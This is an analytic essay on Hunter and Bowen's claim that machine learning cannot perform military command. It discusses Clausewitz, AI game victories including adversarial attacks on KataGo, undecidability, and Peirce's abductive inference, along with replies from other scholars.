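# Hunter and Bowen's case against AI generalship and the replies to it

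## What Hunter and Bowen argue, and against whom

Armed forces have used computers since the 1940s, at first to break codes and aim artillery. A general decides where to fight, with what and for what purpose. Whether a computer could do this work became a practical question only with machine learning, the method behind most present-day artificial intelligence (AI), in which developers fit a system to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Many academics, officers and officials expect such systems to advise commanders, and some expect them to take over part of the job. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, call these expectations dangerously wrong. They argue that war requires a different kind of reasoning from the kind machine learning provides, so no amount of data or computing power will make it fit for command.

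Both authors come to AI from the study of international relations. Cameron Hunter was then a research associate in nuclear politics at the University of Leicester. Bleddyn Bowen, an associate professor in the same school, works on strategic theory and space warfare and had written two books on the military uses of space. In their acknowledgements, they trace the article to a book a colleague had recommended, Erik Larson's *The Myth of AI*, which is about why computers cannot think as people do.

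The title plays on a song from Gilbert and Sullivan's opera *The Pirates of Penzance* (1879). Major-General Stanley, "the very model of a modern Major-General", boasts of his mathematics, history and Greek, then confesses that his military knowledge stops at the start of the century. He resembles what Hunter and Bowen think machine learning would produce, an officer who knows many facts but cannot command. "Model" is also the usual word for a trained AI system.

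The *Journal of Strategic Studies* received the manuscript on 3 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It accepted the article on 24 July 2023 and published it online on 7 August and in print in January 2024. Hunter and Bowen therefore framed their case when AI's most famous successes were still victories at board games, and revised it while large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text, were becoming widely known. Their notes include a little of this newer material, citing a Palantir product that brings language models into military software and a 2023 paper on what happens to generative models that learn from their own output.

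### Command, strategy and narrow AI

Command is the authority to direct armed forces and the decisions people make in exercising it. Hunter and Bowen divide these decisions into tactical and strategic ones, following Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* (1832) remains the central text of strategic theory. He defined tactics as the use of armed forces in an engagement, and strategy as the use of engagements for the purpose of the war. A captain who sends a platoon round the back of a farmhouse makes a tactical decision, while a commander-in-chief who decides whether the farmhouse, or the whole province, is worth a battle makes a strategic one.

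Modern Western armies usually place an "operational" level between the two, where a commander links engagements into a campaign. Hunter and Bowen cite Brett Friedman's *On Operations* (2021), which rejects that level. The dispute matters little here because their conclusion covers both tactics and strategy, and so also applies to anything between them.

In their abstract, Hunter and Bowen use "machine learning" and "narrow AI" as two names for the same thing. Narrow AI ordinarily means AI for a limited range of tasks, such as playing Go or reading X-rays, whereas general AI could do any intellectual task. They write in a note that general AI "only exists in science fiction", and they cite Larson for the view that no known programme of research could lead to it.

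Equating machine learning with narrow AI is harder to defend now than in 2022, when the two mostly went together. "Machine learning" refers to how a system is built, and "narrow" to how much it can do. A large language model is built with machine learning, but it can write software, translate Arabic and discuss Clausewitz, so it is hard to call it narrow. The argument can still apply to such a model, but only if it rests on how the model learns rather than on how many things it can do.

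### The AI optimists

Hunter and Bowen use the term "AI optimists" for those who expect AI to assist with command decisions or to make them. The group includes scholars, serving officers, companies and governments. The article's notes cite official documents such as the UK's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) and a US plan from the same year to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services. In the abstract, Hunter and Bowen accuse "many defence and government leaders" of holding a false view of both AI and war.

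Hunter and Bowen most often target Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London. Fourteen of the article's 128 notes cite *I, Warbot* (2021), his book on AI and armed conflict. Another five cite Keith Dear's "AI and Decision-Making" (*RUSI Journal*, 2019).

Payne developed this position in an earlier paper with Kareem Ayoub. *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* (Payne, 2015) retold part of that paper for military readers. Mission command is the British practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. Satellite links had strained this practice by letting senior officers watch small actions from far away and meddle in them. Payne expected AI to have the opposite effect, because a machine at the scene can decide before a message could reach headquarters and come back. A commander who insists on approving each step gives up the machine's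 main advantage, which could be fatal against an enemy whose machines do not wait for approval. Payne also pointed to a program that had beaten people at poker, which involves hidden cards and is the sort of game to which Clausewitz had compared war.

His two worries were about choices people must make for the machine, not about its skill. Someone has to decide whose lives it may risk. Someone also has to tell it what to fight for and how hard, which is difficult because leaders often discover what they want from a war only as it unfolds.

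By 2021 Payne had extended his claims for AI above the tactical level. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021) about *I, Warbot*, he called it "entirely plausible" that an autonomous system would one day do the operational commander's work, coordinating separate actions and calling forward the reserves. He thought strategy would remain with people, at least in his lifetime, because it depends on questions that machines struggle with, such as what the enemy intends and how hard he will fight to keep what he has. Payne expected AI to serve as a partner in strategy, much as some chess players try out moves on a computer before making them, and he thought general AI was very far off. He said there had to be a "firebreak" somewhere between operations and strategy where humans came in, but conceded that its position was not clear.

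Payne's optimism is guarded. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, sums up his 2021 work as an argument that machines lack the bodily and emotional basis of human strategic judgement, "for better and for worse". Hunter and Bowen could accept much of that. They disagree with Payne about tactics and operations, where he expects machines to excel, and about why machines are limited in strategy. Payne thinks strategic questions are very hard for machines, while Hunter and Bowen think machine learning is the wrong form of reasoning for strategic and tactical questions alike. They also accuse Payne of inconsistency, for describing some aspects of war as "less bounded" and later treating war as unbounded altogether. The complaint has some force, because if war has no fixed bounds at any level, it is harder to explain why machines should master only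 its lower levels.

### The argument from speed

The optimists' most practical argument is that commanders will need AI to keep up with the speed of combat. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, made this argument to Breaking Defense (2021), using Napoleon as his example. Napoleon could stand on a hill, see the whole battlefield and judge it at a glance, an ability known as *coup d'oeil*. A modern commander has no hill from which to see the whole battlefield. Groen did not expect AI to turn every officer into a Napoleon, but he thought combat would move so fast that a commander without AI's help would "always be behind".

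This reasoning draws on the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described combat as a contest between two repeating cycles. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself (makes sense of what he sees in the light of training and experience), decides what to do, and acts. The action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Whoever completes it faster acts on current information while the opponent is still responding to an earlier situation. As JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* recounts, armed forces, businesses and technologists applied this observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, well beyond its original setting, and it has lately become a popular way to explain what AI could do for a military. It is easy to infer that if the faster loop wins, a machine that decides in milliseconds should beat a staff that needs an hour.

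Hunter and Bowen distrust the optimists' fondness for Boyd. They name Payne and James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, as writers who invoke him with approval, and in the same passage they draw on Clausewitz and on Michael Handel's *Masters of War*, a study of the classic strategists. Their larger argument also implies a reply to the argument from speed. A faster loop helps only a side that has read the situation correctly; otherwise it just produces mistakes sooner. Reading the situation means settling on an explanation of what one observes, and on their account, machine learning uses the wrong kind of inference for that step.

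Boyd himself would have accepted part of this. According to HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, he made orientation central to his later work and held that the real advantage came from disrupting the enemy's orientation, and that speed alone was not enough. The reply is weaker where there is little to interpret. A ship can be defended against an incoming missile without a theory of the enemy's intentions, and there milliseconds decide the outcome. Whether the optimist or the sceptic is right depends on how often command resembles missile defence.

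Johnson fits the optimist label less well than Payne does. In an essay for CSIS, a Washington think tank, he argued, much as Hunter and Bowen do, that military decisions require much more than "copious, cheap datasets and inductive machine logic".

### The argument in four steps

The argument borrows two terms from logic. Induction is reasoning from observed cases to further cases or to a general rule. For example, every convoy on this road has so far carried supplies, so the next one will too. Abduction is reasoning from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. If the enemy's guns have gone quiet, the gunners may be short of shells, on the move, or hoping to lure an attack. Someone has to choose among these guesses, often before there is proof. The following is an outline of the case Hunter and Bowen make in their abstract.

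1. War demands decisions by abduction.
2. Machine learning works by induction.
3. Neither form of inference can stand in for the other.
4. So more data or computing power will not make machine learning fit for command, tactical or strategic.

The conclusion follows only from strong readings of the premises. If only some command decisions need abduction, machine learning could take over the others, so premise 1 has to cover command in general. Premise 2 has to describe how a finished system handles a new situation, not just how its developers trained it, because people also learn from experience and end up able to form hypotheses. Premise 3 has to mean that no amount of inductive learning could ever yield a system that performs abduction, or that does as well without it. Few logicians would deny the weaker claim that induction and abduction are different, but that claim isn't enough for Hunter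 and Bowen's argument. Most of the controversy about their article is about whether they can justify the stronger one.

Hunter and Bowen's argument is easy to confuse with two more familiar objections to AI command, that AI fails on unfamiliar inputs and that armies lack suitable data. The many critics who say AI is not yet good enough for these reasons should soften as the systems improve. Hunter and Bowen have no reason to, because they hold that improvement along this path does not lead to command at all. They mark the difference in a note on Adam Aycock and William Glenney, who had denied that a program's mastery of Go amounts to strategy but seemed to allow AI some tactical sense. Hunter and Bowen agree with the denial but find the pair "not pessimistic enough", because Aycock and Glenney had not examined the logical basis of the machine's decisions.

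The other familiar objection is moral. Elke Schwarz, Heather Roff and other writers whom the article cites have raised ethical objections to autonomous weapons and to the loss of human control over them. One can think it wrong to delegate command to a machine however well it performs. Hunter and Bowen's conclusion does not depend on this objection. If they are right, an AI general would make bad decisions even for an army with no moral scruples. The moral objection doesn't depend on their logic either, and would still stand if they were wrong.

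Hunter and Bowen claim that machine learning can never do a general's job, which is bolder than either of these positions and easier to refute. One clear case of machine learning doing the job would seriously weaken their claim, whereas someone who says only that AI is not ready can accept an impressive demonstration and ask for another.

### What the argument leaves open

Hunter and Bowen's argument concerns only the use of AI in command, and even there their abstract grants it a "limited utility". In 2025 both were guests on an episode of the podcast Angry Planet, *The Horror of AI Generals Making Command Decisions*, whose topics included "the very real military uses of AI". Shaheer Ahmad, who restated the argument in 2026 for The Forge, an Australian defence education site, thinks algorithms are well suited to radars, missile guidance and automated weapons, because in those uses they can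 treat the world as stable.

Hunter and Bowen's three premises do not establish when clerical help becomes part of a command decision. Another topic on the podcast's list was "Targeting things is a command decision", which would extend the article's argument to a good deal of existing software. Angry Planet reports that Israeli forces in Gaza have used commercial AI to sort through data, translate Arabic and help pick targets. By that standard, picking targets is a matter of command and translation presumably is not. But Hunter and Bowen also reject predictions that AI will *assist* command decisions, and a translated intercept given to a general assists one.

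Hunter and Bowen also do not rule out a machine that could reason by abduction, but they follow Larson in thinking that nobody knows how to build one. This is a judgement about the state of research in 2023, and a reader could accept their logic and still disagree about that.

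## Is war like a game? Clausewitz, computability and kitsch

A chess program chooses a move by listing the legal ones, working out where each could lead and scoring the results. Hunter and Bowen's first premise, that war demands decisions by abduction, depends on the view that nobody can conduct a war this way. They take that view from Clausewitz. He wrote partly against theorists such as Dietrich von Bülow, who tried to derive rules for a campaign from the angle between an army's target and its supply bases.

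### Why Clausewitz distrusted calculation

Clausewitz, in *On War*, calls war "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale". Each side uses force to impose its will on the other, so the value of a move depends on how a thinking opponent replies. An engineer bridging a river doesn't have this problem. A thinking opponent makes calculation harder but not impossible, since chess programs cope with one by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply.

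Chance adds to the difficulty, but designers of war games had found a way to include it by the end of Clausewitz's lifetime. *The Best of All Possible Wars*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes the games that a group of mostly Prussian retired officers and inventors built between 1770 and 1824. The first was little more than an elaborate form of chess, and one inventor later added dice. Dice have known odds, but a commander often does not know what might happen, let alone how likely it is, and many of the reports he receives are wrong.

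Friction is Clausewitz's word for the accidents and difficulties that separate real war from war on paper. "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," he writes, and he compares acting in war to walking through water. For example, fog hides the enemy, rain holds up a battalion, or a message arrives late. A planner can allow for delay in general but cannot list every accident beforehand, so nobody can reliably predict what an order will lead to.

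The results of a war are hard to score because governments fight for political purposes, which determine how much effort and loss they will accept. Those purposes can also change during the war. An election at home can lead a government to settle for less than victory, whereas the aim of chess remains checkmate throughout the game.

Clausewitz believed that good commanders manage despite all this, partly through *coup d'oeil*, the rapid grasp of a truth that an ordinary mind would miss or would see only after long reflection. *Clausewitzian Coup d'Oeil* (Rapin, 2024) argues that this truth is the right decision itself, and that modern writers often misread the term as a talent for spotting the right moment or place to attack. Clausewitz had a separate name for the sense of terrain, and he wanted *coup d'oeil* to lose its association with eyesight. Groen's picture of Napoleon surveying the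 field from a hill is therefore closer to the older, visual sense of the term than to Clausewitz's.

Human commanders face these obstacles too, and Clausewitz thought few people had the genius to overcome them. They most hinder anyone who hopes to command from a rulebook. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a study of responsibility for autonomous weapons, quotes his warning that no model of the art of war can support a commander at all times, because "talent and genius operate outside the rules". But machine-learning systems do not work from a rulebook, so his argument does not settle whether they could acquire something like a commander's talent.

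### Kitsch and the battle of 73 Easting

Kitsch ordinarily means tacky, sentimental art. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, Larson applies the word to a way of thinking about AI that replaces an account of how thinking works with a stirring story about machines that will equal and then surpass us. The story appeals because it leaves out the difficult parts. Hunter and Bowen extend the criticism to "kitsch visions of war", in which people mistake a comforting simplification for war itself.

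Hunter and Bowen object in part to the habit of reducing war to battles. They say in a note, however, that many manual wargames avoid this narrow focus and take pains to simulate friction, and they blame the optimists for choosing their examples selectively.

One of their own examples is a simulation of a tank battle from the 1991 Gulf War. On 26 February, American armoured cavalry ran into Iraq's Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. One American troop destroyed 28 tanks in about 23 minutes without losing a vehicle. Researchers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, then reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles from interviews with the soldiers, radio recordings and other records. Viewers could watch the battle from any angle, and planners could rerun it with different equipment.

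The reconstruction was impressive, but the battle was well suited to being recorded because it was short, took place in open desert, and left the winners in control of the ground. The researchers could question the American crews far more easily than the Iraqi ones. Even a perfect copy would have left out most of what makes the Gulf War hard to judge. The coalition won overwhelmingly, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and the United States went to war with him again in 2003. A system trained on such reconstructions could become very good at desert tank battles without learning anything about whether to fight them.

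Every staff map leaves things out, so omission alone does not make a simplification kitsch. Soldiers can learn a good deal from 73 Easting as long as they remember what is missing. The kitsch charge applies to people who forget, and there is some evidence that officials do. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom Hunter and Bowen cite, examined the US National Security Commission on AI in *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022). She judged the commission's prediction that AI would "transform all aspects of military affairs" to be "more faith-based than demonstrable", and found that the commission treated the known weaknesses of existing systems as reasons to invest more. If failure and success both count in favour of a technology, it is hard to test whether enthusiasm for it is justified. Even so, a belief held for bad reasons can be true, so the kitsch charge cannot show that AI is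 unfit for command.

### The games machines won, and one they lost

Optimists can point to AI's series of victories over human champions. The American Go E-Journal reports that AlphaGo's success had astonished experts at workshops on AI and nuclear war that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, held in 2017. The experts thought decisions in Go were far simpler than those in nuclear war, but considered it reasonable to expect that by 2040 an AI might play parts of military wargames at a superhuman level.

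The machines won in different ways. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 480 specialised chips to examine around 200 million positions a second. It searched through sequences of moves and replies, abandoning a line once it had found a better alternative. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that weighed the pieces, the safety of the king and thousands of other features. Engineers and chess masters had supplied most of the knowledge in that formula. Deep Blue barely used machine learning, so we can learn little from its victory about what induction can do.

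This method worked poorly for Go, because a player usually has a couple of hundred legal moves and nobody could write a good scoring formula. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It used two neural networks. One had learned, at first from human games, which moves looked promising. The other had learned from the program's games against itself to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo searched ahead along the promising moves, using these estimates and quick simulated games to decide which lines to explore further.

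AlphaGo learned from examples to pick a few good moves from hundreds at a glance, which looks a little like *coup d'oeil*. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that machines can't have intuition. But AlphaGo's search also depended on knowing exactly what the board would look like after any sequence of moves, and no commander has that kind of knowledge in war.

AlphaDogfight, a DARPA competition held in August 2020, came closer to combat. A program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator, a result cited by Payne, Johnson and several other writers. The program had perfect information about the other aircraft's position, which a real pilot would not. Hunter and Bowen also credit Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, two scholars of military technology, with the objection that a simpler threat fooled an AI that had grown too used to complex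 ones. These are fair objections to the simulator, but in 2023 the US Air Force flew an AI-controlled jet in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. A dogfight still has few possible manoeuvres and an obvious aim, so success there supports the case for AI in close combat more than the case for AI in command.

Hunter and Bowen's best evidence from games is the defeat of KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional. In February 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, had won 14 of 15 games against it. Pelrine built a large ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board, and KataGo did not defend the group until it was too late. He had learned the tactic from a second program, which Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues had trained solely to find KataGo's weaknesses. Their paper, *Adversarial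 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), reports that this program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo but lost to human amateurs, because it played badly apart from this one exploit.

Later work showed that the weakness was hard to remove. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions from earlier attacks, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against every version, usually with a variation on the same encirclement.

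This result matters for command because an enemy will look for such weaknesses. Hunter and Bowen discussed the idea that "the enemy gets a vote" on Angry Planet. KataGo had played millions of games under fixed rules and still misjudged a threat that a competent human would see, which suggests it had learned which positions tend to win without fully learning why. But the finding doesn't show that induction must fail. The attacking programs were also trained by machine learning, and they could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, which few enemies could do with a secret military system. Human generals also have blind spots that an opponent can exploit. KataGo's weakness is a strong reason not to leave such a system unsupervised, but most humans who play it without knowing the trick will lose.

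### Undecidability

Some games are too large to solve by calculation. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and in 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer at the University of Alberta solved it, proving that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. But Go has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Since that number is finite, a method for finding perfect play exists in principle, but no computer could finish running it. AlphaGo was able to beat Lee Sedol without finding perfect play.

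Hunter and Bowen think war also presents another kind of obstacle, undecidability, which they call "the biggest hurdle we identify". A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm can answer all of them correctly, however much time and memory it has. Alan Turing found the standard example in 1936, when he proved that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether the program will eventually stop. Hunter and Bowen complain that Payne mentions Turing's work and Kurt Gödel's without explaining how AI would get past undecidability.

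Their example is the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) proved that playing it perfectly is at least as hard as Turing's problem by arranging the cards so that the game works as a computer. A row of creatures serves as the computer's memory, where each creature's type represents a symbol and its strength represents its place in the row. One player must cast a spell that kills the creature at the current position. Its death triggers another card, which writes a new symbol by creating a new creature. Further spells shift the row left or right, and the cycle repeats.

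With the right starting arrangement, the cards can run any program, and the first player wins if and only if the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict the winner could therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The construction uses cards that are legal in tournaments.

The fact that a card game can be undecidable does not show that something as complicated as war is beyond any algorithm. Churchill and colleagues' theorem rules out a method that plays perfectly in every case, but not a program that plays better than people, and a general needs only to beat the other general. The theorem also concerns the hardest cases, which the three researchers had to construct with great care, while ordinary games of Magic may be manageable.

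In their construction, every remaining move is forced for both players, so skill, judgement and *coup d'oeil* would be useless. The proof also does not depend on chance or hidden information, so it has little to do with the uncertainty that Clausewitz described.

Undecidability also limits human commanders, unless human minds can do what no algorithm can. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have used Gödel's work to argue that they can, but most logicians reject the argument. If human minds have no such ability, undecidability gives no reason to prefer a human general to a machine.

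### No fixed rules, no agreed score

Hunter and Bowen have a better answer, but it requires them to give up the comparison with Magic. Mathematicians can prove a game undecidable only because it has exact rules. Churchill and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm can always work out the next state of a Magic game from the present state and a legal move. Nobody can write such an algorithm for war, because of what Clausewitz called friction. War also has no list of legal moves. In June 2025 Ukraine hid drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. An opponent who had prepared only for the usual ways of attacking an airbase would not have anticipated this.

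War has no agreed score either. Clausewitz observed that its result is never absolute, because a defeated state may regard defeat as a passing evil that later politics can repair. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead, but the United States lost the war. The lack of a score is a serious problem for systems that learn as AlphaGo did, by playing millions of games that each have a clear winner. A simulator can supply the games, but its designers have to decide in advance what can happen and what counts as winning. The system will then become good at war as its designers imagine it, and their idea of war may be kitsch.

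Shaheer Ahmad's essay for The Forge adds another reason for doubt by arguing that war is non-linear, meaning that small disturbances can have large and unexpected effects. Ahmad's main example is the crisis of May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other's military sites with surface-to-surface missiles and attack drones, for what Ahmad calls the first time in their history. Pakistan also shot down Indian aircraft, although the two countries dispute how many. Ahmad argues that both sides departed from their established rules of engagement and from the usual models of escalation, in which states escalate one step at a time.

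The crisis is good evidence against those models but weaker evidence against machine learning, because Ahmad does not report any failed attempt to predict events with AI. Non-linearity alone does not rule out prediction by machine learning either. Weather is a textbook non-linear system, yet in 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on about four decades of weather records, forecast it up to ten days ahead more accurately than the leading conventional model on most measures. War differs from weather because people can change their plans in response to a forecast, and because no army has forty years of comparable daily records of war.

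Ahmad, like Hunter and Bowen, treats the nature of war as fixed. Baptiste Alloui-Cros asked in *Military Strategy Magazine* in 2022 whether AI might change it. Compagnoni (2023) asked the same about general AI in the same magazine, in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, and called the permanence of war's nature "an article of faith". If machines came to make most decisions on both sides, fear and exhaustion might matter less than they do in Clausewitz's account. But governments would still disagree about what they were fighting for, and each would still try to surprise the other.

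War has no fixed rules or agreed score, which is a strong objection to treating command as a larger game of Go. But the objection is narrower than Hunter and Bowen need, because some tactical tasks, such as dogfighting, come close to having both. It also applies to one way of training a machine rather than to machine learning as a whole. A large language model does not choose from a list of legal moves, so an officer can describe a situation that no game designer foresaw and ask it what the enemy might be doing.

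## Does command need a kind of inference that AI lacks?

An officer who asks a language model what the enemy might be doing wants an explanation. Hunter and Bowen hold that machine learning cannot supply one, because it applies patterns from past cases to new ones, and explaining a fact takes a different kind of inference. The distinction comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who worked on it from the 1860s until his death in 1914.

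### Peirce's three kinds of inference

Peirce illustrated abduction with a bag of beans. In the version given by The Cynefin Co, a consultancy, someone knows that all the beans from this bag are white and that these beans are white, and infers that these beans are from this bag.

An intelligence analyst can reason in the same way. Suppose every unit in the enemy's guards corps carries a new type of radio. If the analyst knows that a guards unit holds a certain village, she can deduce that one of the radios is there, and this must be true if her premises are. If she instead knows about only nine of the corps's ten units, and all nine have the radio, she can infer by induction that the tenth has it too. If a listening post picks up the new radio on a quiet stretch of the front, she may suspect by abduction that a guards unit has moved in. She could easily be wrong, since the enemy may have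 given the radio to other units or sent one operator there to mislead her.

In 1903 Peirce set out the form of abduction roughly like this:

> Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
> If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
> So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

This is a fallacy if treated as a deduction, because many things other than A could explain C. Peirce claimed only that it gives a reason to suspect A. In his later work he treated the three kinds of inference as stages of one inquiry, in which abduction proposes a hypothesis, deduction works out what else should be true if it is right, and induction compares those predictions with experience. The analyst who suspects a guards unit would expect fresh tank tracks behind the front, and could send a drone to look for them.

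Hunter and Bowen use "abduction" more loosely. In the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*, William Barry and Blair Wilcox of the US Army War College adopt Hunter and Bowen's argument and quote their terms, describing induction as "deciding based on predictions drawn from prior observation" and abduction as "deciding in the face of the unknown and unknowable". The second phrase describes a commander's circumstances, whereas Peirce described a way of reasoning that begins with something known. The phrase would also cover a roulette player, who decides in the face of the unknowable without explaining anything.

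Barry and Wilcox also quote Hunter and Bowen as saying that command takes "multiple kinds of logical inference" and the judgement to know when to use each. This is more plausible than the simpler claim that war demands abduction, since a staff working out how much fuel a brigade needs is mostly deducing. It also means that even a machine capable of all three kinds of inference would have to recognise which one a situation called for.

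### Hume, black swans and the other side of the hill

In the eighteenth century David Hume questioned induction by asking what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. Replying that it always has assumes the very thing he was asking about. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, Hunter and Bowen cite work on Hume's problem alongside Larson's discussion of black swans. Europeans had seen only white swans until Dutch sailors found black ones in Australia in 1697. The writer Nassim Taleb later gave the name to rare events that have enormous effects and that nobody expected. A system that has learned from past campaigns has no examples of a method of attack that no one has tried.

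Hume's problem of induction is as serious for people as for machines. It also applies to abduction, since an analyst finds a feint plausible because enemies have feinted before. The problem is therefore no reason to prefer a human general. Black swans are a more practical worry, because it is unclear what a system can do when its records are no help.

Hunter and Bowen rely on Larson for the claim that induction cannot turn into abduction. He argues that a puzzling fact has an unlimited number of possible explanations, that people somehow pick out the few worth considering, and that nobody knows how to program a computer to do this. *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021), part of a Mind Matters series reviewing Larson's book, attributes this difficulty to the fact that what computers "know" must be "painstakingly programmed". That fairly describes the expert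 systems of the 1980s, whose developers typed in the rules one by one. Hunter and Bowen similarly note that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had human-written rules to guide its inductions. A large language model, however, learns about bridges and feints from text, without anyone typing in that knowledge.

Their evidence from commanders includes the Duke of Wellington's best-known remark about generalship, recorded in the *Croker Papers*, the letters and diaries of the politician John Wilson Croker. While travelling together in 1852, Wellington and Croker passed the time by guessing what terrain lay beyond each hill. When Croker was surprised at how well Wellington guessed, the duke replied that he had spent his life doing it, and that the whole business of war was "to find out what you don't know by what you do".

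This is good evidence that commanders must infer what they cannot see, but weaker evidence that they do so by abduction, since induction also leads from the known to the unknown. A commander who has crossed many hills, as Wellington had, can predict the next valley from the previous ones.

### A bridge built in daylight

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry that Hunter and Bowen cite distinguishes two meanings of "abduction". Peirce was mainly interested in how people come up with hypotheses. i2Insights' *Why complex problems need abductive reasoning* follows him in treating abduction as the method of scientific discovery. Most philosophers today use the word for choosing the best explanation from those already available.

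Suppose an enemy starts building a bridge across a river, in the open and in daylight. A staff officer thinks of three explanations: the main attack will come here, the bridge is a feint to draw troops away from somewhere else, or engineers are doing routine work. Based on what she knew before the bridge appeared, she gives these explanations probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. She then estimates how likely the enemy would be to build so openly in each case. An army preparing its main attack would usually hide the work, but one that is feinting wants to be seen. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and divides by the sum of the three products, which is 0.27.

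| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of building openly | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Feint | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Routine work | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

The feint was the least likely explanation at first and is now the most likely. A computer can do this arithmetic instantly, and machine learning can help with the inputs, for example by estimating from past operations how often armies build bridges in daylight. If abduction means choosing the best explanation on a list, a machine can do it.

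But the enemy may have a purpose that is not on the list. Perhaps he wants her artillery to fire at the bridge so that he can locate the guns. The officer can allow for such surprises by giving "something else" a prior of 0.1 and reducing her other priors by a tenth. To apply Bayes' rule, she then needs to know how likely the enemy would be to build openly if "something else" were true. She cannot say until she knows what the other purpose is, and the rule gives her no way to come up with it. If she guesses 0.1, the posterior for "something else" is about 0.04, and if she guesses 0.9, it is about 0.27.

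Peirce's schema has the same gap. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that A already appears in the second line, so whoever uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Hunter and Bowen's argument must therefore be about inventing explanations, and they need to show that no system built by machine learning could have thought of the trap for the guns.

### Can machine learning produce abduction?

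The way developers train a system does not settle what kind of reasoning it can do. They train a language model largely by having it predict the next word in a vast amount of text, which is an inductive procedure. But the text includes medical diagnoses, detective stories and intelligence reports, and a system that predicts such text well has to produce plausible explanations. Hunter and Bowen could answer that it only recombines explanations people have written. But much of what a staff officer suggests also comes from her reading and training, and people do not conclude from this that she cannot reason by abduction.

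Barry and Wilcox agree with Hunter and Bowen here. They say the design of generative models will "inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances", and they cite a "bounded novelty theorem" of Barry's. Their article doesn't state the theorem's assumptions or give its proof, so the citation alone gives their claim little support.

Some scholars reject the premise that machine learning is purely inductive. Stark (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences*, argues that many machine-learning analyses rest on abduction after the fact. A program that infers someone's mood from a photograph, for instance, is guessing at a hidden cause from a visible sign. Stark objects that people mistake these guesses for reliable, repeatable findings. *Learning How to Learn*, an essay on Peirce and neural networks, also finds a "conjectural basis" in machine learning and objects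 to reducing it to statistics. If these accounts are right, Hunter and Bowen have misdescribed the technology, but a commander still has reason to distrust it.

Other branches of AI have worked on abduction for decades. In abductive logic programming, developed around 1990, a programmer writes down rules about how things work and a set of facts that might be true. Given an observation, the program searches that set for facts that, together with the rules, would imply the observation without contradicting anything known. The program can only choose from the facts in the set, but it can combine them in ways the programmer never considered. The method in Inoue's *Meta-Level Abduction* comes closer to invention because it can add missing causal links, and even unknown causes, to an incomplete network, though a person still has to work out what those causes are.

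Defence agencies have wanted abductive reasoning tools for some time. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues ‘Abductive’ Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes an American programme to build an engine that would generate "explicit alternative interpretations of events" from conflicting and possibly deceptive sources. A company working with DARPA conceded at the time that no abductive system could yet work on a large scale.

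Logic programs are not machine learning, so they do not refute Hunter and Bowen directly. But they make it risky to infer "AI lacks abduction" from "machine learning lacks abduction", especially since developers can combine the two kinds of system. Barry and Wilcox want the US Army to invest in hybrids of symbolic and generative AI. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that criticisms of one type of military AI often do not apply to another. They cite Hunter and Bowen among those exploring the problems AI creates for command.

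Researchers have also tested language models on abduction. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*, gave models incomplete descriptions of invented worlds and observations that the descriptions could not explain. The models had to propose hypotheses to explain the observations, and simpler hypotheses scored higher. The models coped with simple worlds but struggled as the worlds became more complicated. He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, collected more than 50,000 hypotheses from nine models on 1,500 problems. They scored each set on whether its hypotheses fitted the observations, made predictions about new cases and differed in substance from one another. Training models on these measures, without giving them correct answers, raised the scores.

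These results suggest that models can perform abduction to some degree and improve at it with training, which is hard to reconcile with the view that machine learning is inherently unsuited to it. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and neither included an enemy trying to deceive the model.

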